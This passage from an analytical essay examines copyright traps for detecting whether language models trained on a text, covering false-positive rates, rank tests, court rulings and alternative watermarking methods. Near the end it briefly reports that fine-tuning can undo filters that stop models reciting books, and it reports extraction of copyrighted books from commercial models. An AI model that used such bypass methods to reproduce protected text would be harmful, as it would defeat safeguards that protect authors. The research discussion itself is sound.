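A developer could remove traps without deleting every near-copy. Cui and colleagues built a simple filter to do this. In a sample of 10 million tokens, they counted how often each run of 5, 10 or 20 tokens occurred and computed its average loss under Llama-3.2-3B, a small public model. Planted passages with 25 identical copies stood out clearly enough for a basic classifier to detect them.

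The test made traps easy to find, because few ordinary passages occur 25 times in so small a sample. In a full training set, far more ordinary passages would be repeated that often. But naturally repeated passages tend to have low perplexity, so a frequent passage with high perplexity would look suspicious in a collection of any size. Unfortunately for owners, those are also the traps that CroissantLLM memorised best. Fuzzy copies would probably not hide them, since changing four tokens in 100 leaves most runs of five or ten tokens intact.

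A developer could also remove hidden traps without looking for them, by discarding any text that a browser would not display. Shilov and colleagues designed fuzzy traps to survive routine cleaning, but they acknowledge that an informed and motivated developer could remove them with methods aimed at traps. Meeus and colleagues had already warned that publishing their research would make this easier.

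## What traps can prove for a copyright holder

An owner who detects a trap still has to convince others that it shows a model was trained on their work. The first coverage made this sound easy. Brogan and Ralton, who announced the work for Imperial in 2024, wrote that an owner would be able to "confidently prove" unauthorised training. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä likewise called traps "a new way to prove it" in MIT Technology Review's *A new tool for copyright holders...*

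Meeus and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.748 at best, which means that when a planted trap was compared with a held-back one, the held-back trap looked more like training data about one time in four. Traps suit large publishers better than individual authors, as a reader commenting on Slashdot's *'Copyright Traps' Could Tell Writers If an AI Has Scraped Their Work* (2024) pointed out. The reader also objected that no single writer produces the terabytes of text needed to hide a trap from deduplication, but this misreads the paper, where the terabytes are the developer's training set, not the owner's documents.

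Brogan and Ralton understated the work's standing by describing it as not peer-reviewed, even though they also cited the ICML proceedings. ICML reviews papers before accepting them.

They also reported that the group intended to build a tool that people could use to make and insert their own traps. The group published its code, but no announcement of a finished tool has turned up, nor has any example of a publisher or a party to a lawsuit using traps. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that publishers don't use traps, since announcing a trap would help developers remove it.

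### Why an AUC is not proof in a single case

If an owner tests one trapped book and gets a Ratio score of 0.79, the AUC does not show how often a model that had never trained on the trap would score that low or lower. If that happens often, the score does not justify an accusation.

Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, whom Heikkilä quoted in the article, soon afterwards co-wrote a paper on this problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference can't supply the missing number. They define the false-positive rate as

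$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right]$$

Here $x$ is the owner's text, $D_0$ is the developer's training set without it, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the score, and $S$ is the range of scores the owner would treat as a detection. Estimating this rate directly would require training the model many times on $D_0$. An outsider doesn't have $D_0$ and could not afford the training anyway.

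Owners therefore resort to comparing their text with texts the model cannot have trained on. A newspaper might use articles it published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict them worse for that reason alone. The same flaw inflated the scores of the 2023 book detectors.

Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but it creates other problems. Developers' stated cutoff dates are not always accurate. A developer may also have scraped the newspaper a year before the cutoff. The newspaper would then be testing articles the model never trained on and leaving out the older ones it did train on.

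Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. That comparison is flawed because final versions tend to be better than drafts. Zhang and colleagues also object that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as well have published a book about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because so many Wikipedia pages mention Harry Potter.

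These objections apply to evidence already put forward. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 books published by O'Reilly Media, using a method that turns detection into a multiple-choice task. The method reached an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on the paywalled parts of the books. It found no sign of the books in the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which makes it somewhat less likely that the GPT-4o result merely reflects differences between texts. Although 0.82 is higher than the AUC for any trap in CroissantLLM, it is arguably weaker proof, because nobody chose at random which texts to publish.

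### Ranking one trap against the unused ones

With traps, the owner can make that random choice by generating 100, publishing one drawn at random and keeping the other 99 secret. Once the suspect model is available, the owner uses it to score all 100 and checks where the published trap ranks.

If the model never trained on the published trap, that trap is simply a random pick from the 100. Some trap has to rank first, and the chance that the owner happened to draw that one is 1 in 100. So if the published trap does rank first, the p-value is 0.01. More generally, if the owner counts any of the top $k$ places as a detection and the pool $\mathcal{X}$ contains $|\mathcal{X}|$ traps, then

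$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

This holds for any model and any score, and the owner needs to know nothing about the training data. A poor score makes the test miss training on the marked text more often, but it doesn't produce more false accusations.

Zhang and colleagues discuss copyright traps as an example of this approach, but note that Meeus and colleagues did not consider a rank test or show how to limit false positives. The Imperial method already produces held-back traps in the same way as planted ones, so to fix this, an owner only has to save a pool of held-back traps and choose at random which traps to plant.

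The 1 per cent figure depends on the owner's honesty. An owner who saw the scores before naming the published trap could always pick the one that ranked first. Owners could prevent this by depositing the full list and a record of the draw with a third party before publication. Owners can also mislead themselves by running many tests. If an owner tests one trap on 20 models and accuses the developer of any model on which it ranks first, the risk of at least one false accusation could be as high as 20 per cent.

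A p-value of 0.01 means that a model trained without the trap would give a result at least this strong one time in a hundred. It does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the developer used the document, because that chance also depends on the other evidence and on how often the test succeeds when a model did train on the trap.

Zhang and colleagues also require that publishing the trap not affect other texts in the training data. Hidden gibberish mostly meets this condition, since nobody will discuss or quote it. But another site might republish the whole article, including the trap, and the developer might have taken it from there. The test would then correctly show that the model was trained on the trap, but not that the developer had scraped the owner's site.

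### Ten traps instead of one

The rank test keeps false alarms rare, but a single trap will usually miss. A rough calculation shows how often. It is an illustration, not a measurement, and it assumes that the scores of planted and held-back traps follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Let $d$ be the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

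where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.748 gives a $d$ of about 0.945. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a score has to lie 2.326 standard deviations from the held-back average, on the side that suggests training. A planted trap gets that far with probability $\Phi(0.945 - 2.326)$, or about 8 per cent. So even with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, the owner would miss about eleven cases out of twelve.

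Averaging the scores of several independent traps helps a lot, because much of the random variation cancels out. With $n$ traps, the effective distance grows to $d\sqrt{n}$. With ten traps it is 2.99, and the owner would detect about 75 per cent of cases. The table gives the same calculation for two weaker results, the 0.704 from the group's later retest of the CroissantLLM traps and the 0.639 for traps with 100 copies each.

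| AUC of a single trap | Cases caught with one trap | Cases caught with ten traps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.639 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.704 | 6% | 53% |
| 0.748 | 8% | 75% |

To extend the rank test to this case, the owner publishes one randomly drawn trap from each of ten pools and later compares their average score with the averages of other random selections from the same pools.

The calculation also suggests that owners may do better with more traps and fewer copies of each. Ten traps with 1,000 copies each take up a million tokens. About 36 traps with 100 copies each would also catch 75 per cent of cases, but would take up 360,000 tokens. Nobody has tested this prediction, which assumes that the developer collected all the trapped documents.

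*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter threshold than 1 per cent, 1 in 10,000, because a false accusation could have serious legal consequences. At that threshold, the ten strongest traps would catch only about 23 per cent of cases. More traps could make up the difference for a publisher with a large archive, but not for a writer with one book.

### Access to the probabilities

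All of this assumes that the owner can get the model's probability for every token of the trap. This is easy with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but harder with commercial services. Shetty and colleagues write that these probabilities can be hard to get for proprietary models, and *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as rarely available in practice. Some services may report probabilities only for text that the model generates, which is not enough because the owner has to score their own text.

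Shetty and colleagues suggest that a neutral party, such as a court-appointed arbiter, could run the test on a closed model. This seems workable, but it makes the trap less valuable, because a court that can order a developer to give an arbiter access to its model can probably also order it to disclose its training data. Searching that data for the article would be simpler and more conclusive. The test would be most useful if the developer had deleted the data or kept poor records.

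Traps also can't help with text already in circulation, because the owner has to plant them before publication. A developer that scraped an archive in 2023 will have the unmarked version, even if the owner adds traps later. A news site can start marking new articles, but traps won't help a novelist whose books have been online for ten years.

### What proof of training is worth in court

Researchers who work on such methods tend to assume that lawsuits are held up by a lack of proof. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026), which proposes another kind of hidden marker, describes the absence of a rigorous forensic method as a critical obstacle in copyright cases. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give a different picture. They count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training,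 and note that the defendants in the training cases concede that their data contains the works and argue that copying them was fair use. (Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, including ones against Meta and Anthropic.)

If the developer admits the copying, the copyright holder doesn't need a trap to prove it. Traps are more useful when a developer refuses to say what it trained on, which is probably a more common problem for a small publisher than for The New York Times.

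Training on copyrighted work may be lawful even when nobody disputes that it happened. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training. The judge in the Meta case stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. A court in Delaware had already rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, mainly because Ross was building a competitor to the legal research service whose material it had copied. In September 2026 an appeals court also rejected the defence, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Market harm was central to these disputes, and a trap provides no evidence of it.

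A trap might help more with the question of how a developer got the text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Anthropic ruling on fair use as covering lawfully acquired books. A publisher could put one trap in the free version of its articles and another in the subscribers' version. Detecting the subscribers' trap in a model would suggest that the developer had obtained text from behind the paywall, though it would not show who had copied the text or whether they had permission.

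The location of the training can matter too. In Britain, Getty Images largely abandoned its main claim against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Even a perfect trap would not have helped, since it would leave the same trace wherever the model was trained.

Courts have also begun to consider whether a model contains a copy of its training data. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained song lyrics that appeared in its outputs, while the High Court in London found that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy of Getty's images. American courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where someone can extract the work from the model without much difficulty. A trap test can succeed on a model that would never output the trap, so a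 positive result would do little to meet that standard.

### Other ways to get evidence

Several newer methods avoid adding gibberish by marking the owner's sentences instead. In SPECTRA, a method by Shetty and colleagues, a language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. The owner publishes one that gets a score close to the original's from a separate scoring model. Later, the owner checks whether the suspect model favours the published paraphrases over the originals more than the scoring model does.

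The researchers tested this by continuing to train a model of 410 million parameters on 5 billion tokens that included small sets of marked text. The p-values for the four sets ranged from about $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-60}$, far smaller than a single trap could give. But three of the four sets had p-values of 0.02 or lower before the model had trained on the marked text. These were above the researchers' strict threshold, but they would count as detections at the usual threshold of 0.05. The test assumes that two different models would respond alike to a paraphrase if neither had trained on it, which evidently isn't quite true. A random draw needs no such assumption, so a trap's modest p-value of 0.01 is easier to defend.

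German, Antebi and colleagues (2025), in *LexiMark*, replace a few words in each sentence with less predictable synonyms. In a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters, they needed about six marked records and six comparison records to reach a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 of each without marking. They rate inserted random sequences, close relatives of traps, as easy to spot and remove. Their own marks are harder to find, but a developer who knows the method can remove them by swapping unpredictable words for common ones. The method also changes the author's wording. In their example, a board that "discussed" a merger in the original "argued" about it in the marked version, a change few journalists would accept.

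TRACE, a method developed by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, does not need token probabilities. A language model rewrites the owner's text while a secret key slightly influences its choice of words. A model trained on the rewritten text picks up some of the same bias, which the owner can look for in the text it generates. On models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters, most results were overwhelmingly significant, although two were only just significant. The researchers mainly fine-tuned the models on the marked data over three passes, which makes detection much easier than when a few articles are mixed into trillions of tokens. If TRACE worked in pretraining, it would remove the biggest obstacle to testing commercial models.

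The most persuasive evidence is long passages of a book that the model has written out, which a judge can compare with the original. Unlike traps, this evidence requires no preparation. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept it as sound proof of training when the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt is short, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance.

Extracting text from a model can work very well for famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Lemley, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books, including *1984*, almost entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering nearly all of two in-copyright books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. Filters that stop a model from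 reciting books may not prevent this, since *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning can bring the recitation back.

Lemley and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested did not memorise most books, in whole or in part. Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 per cent or less of the book they were trying to extract in most of their experiments. A copyright owner whose work is too obscure to be extracted from a model has more reason to try traps, but would have to plant them before the developer collects the text.
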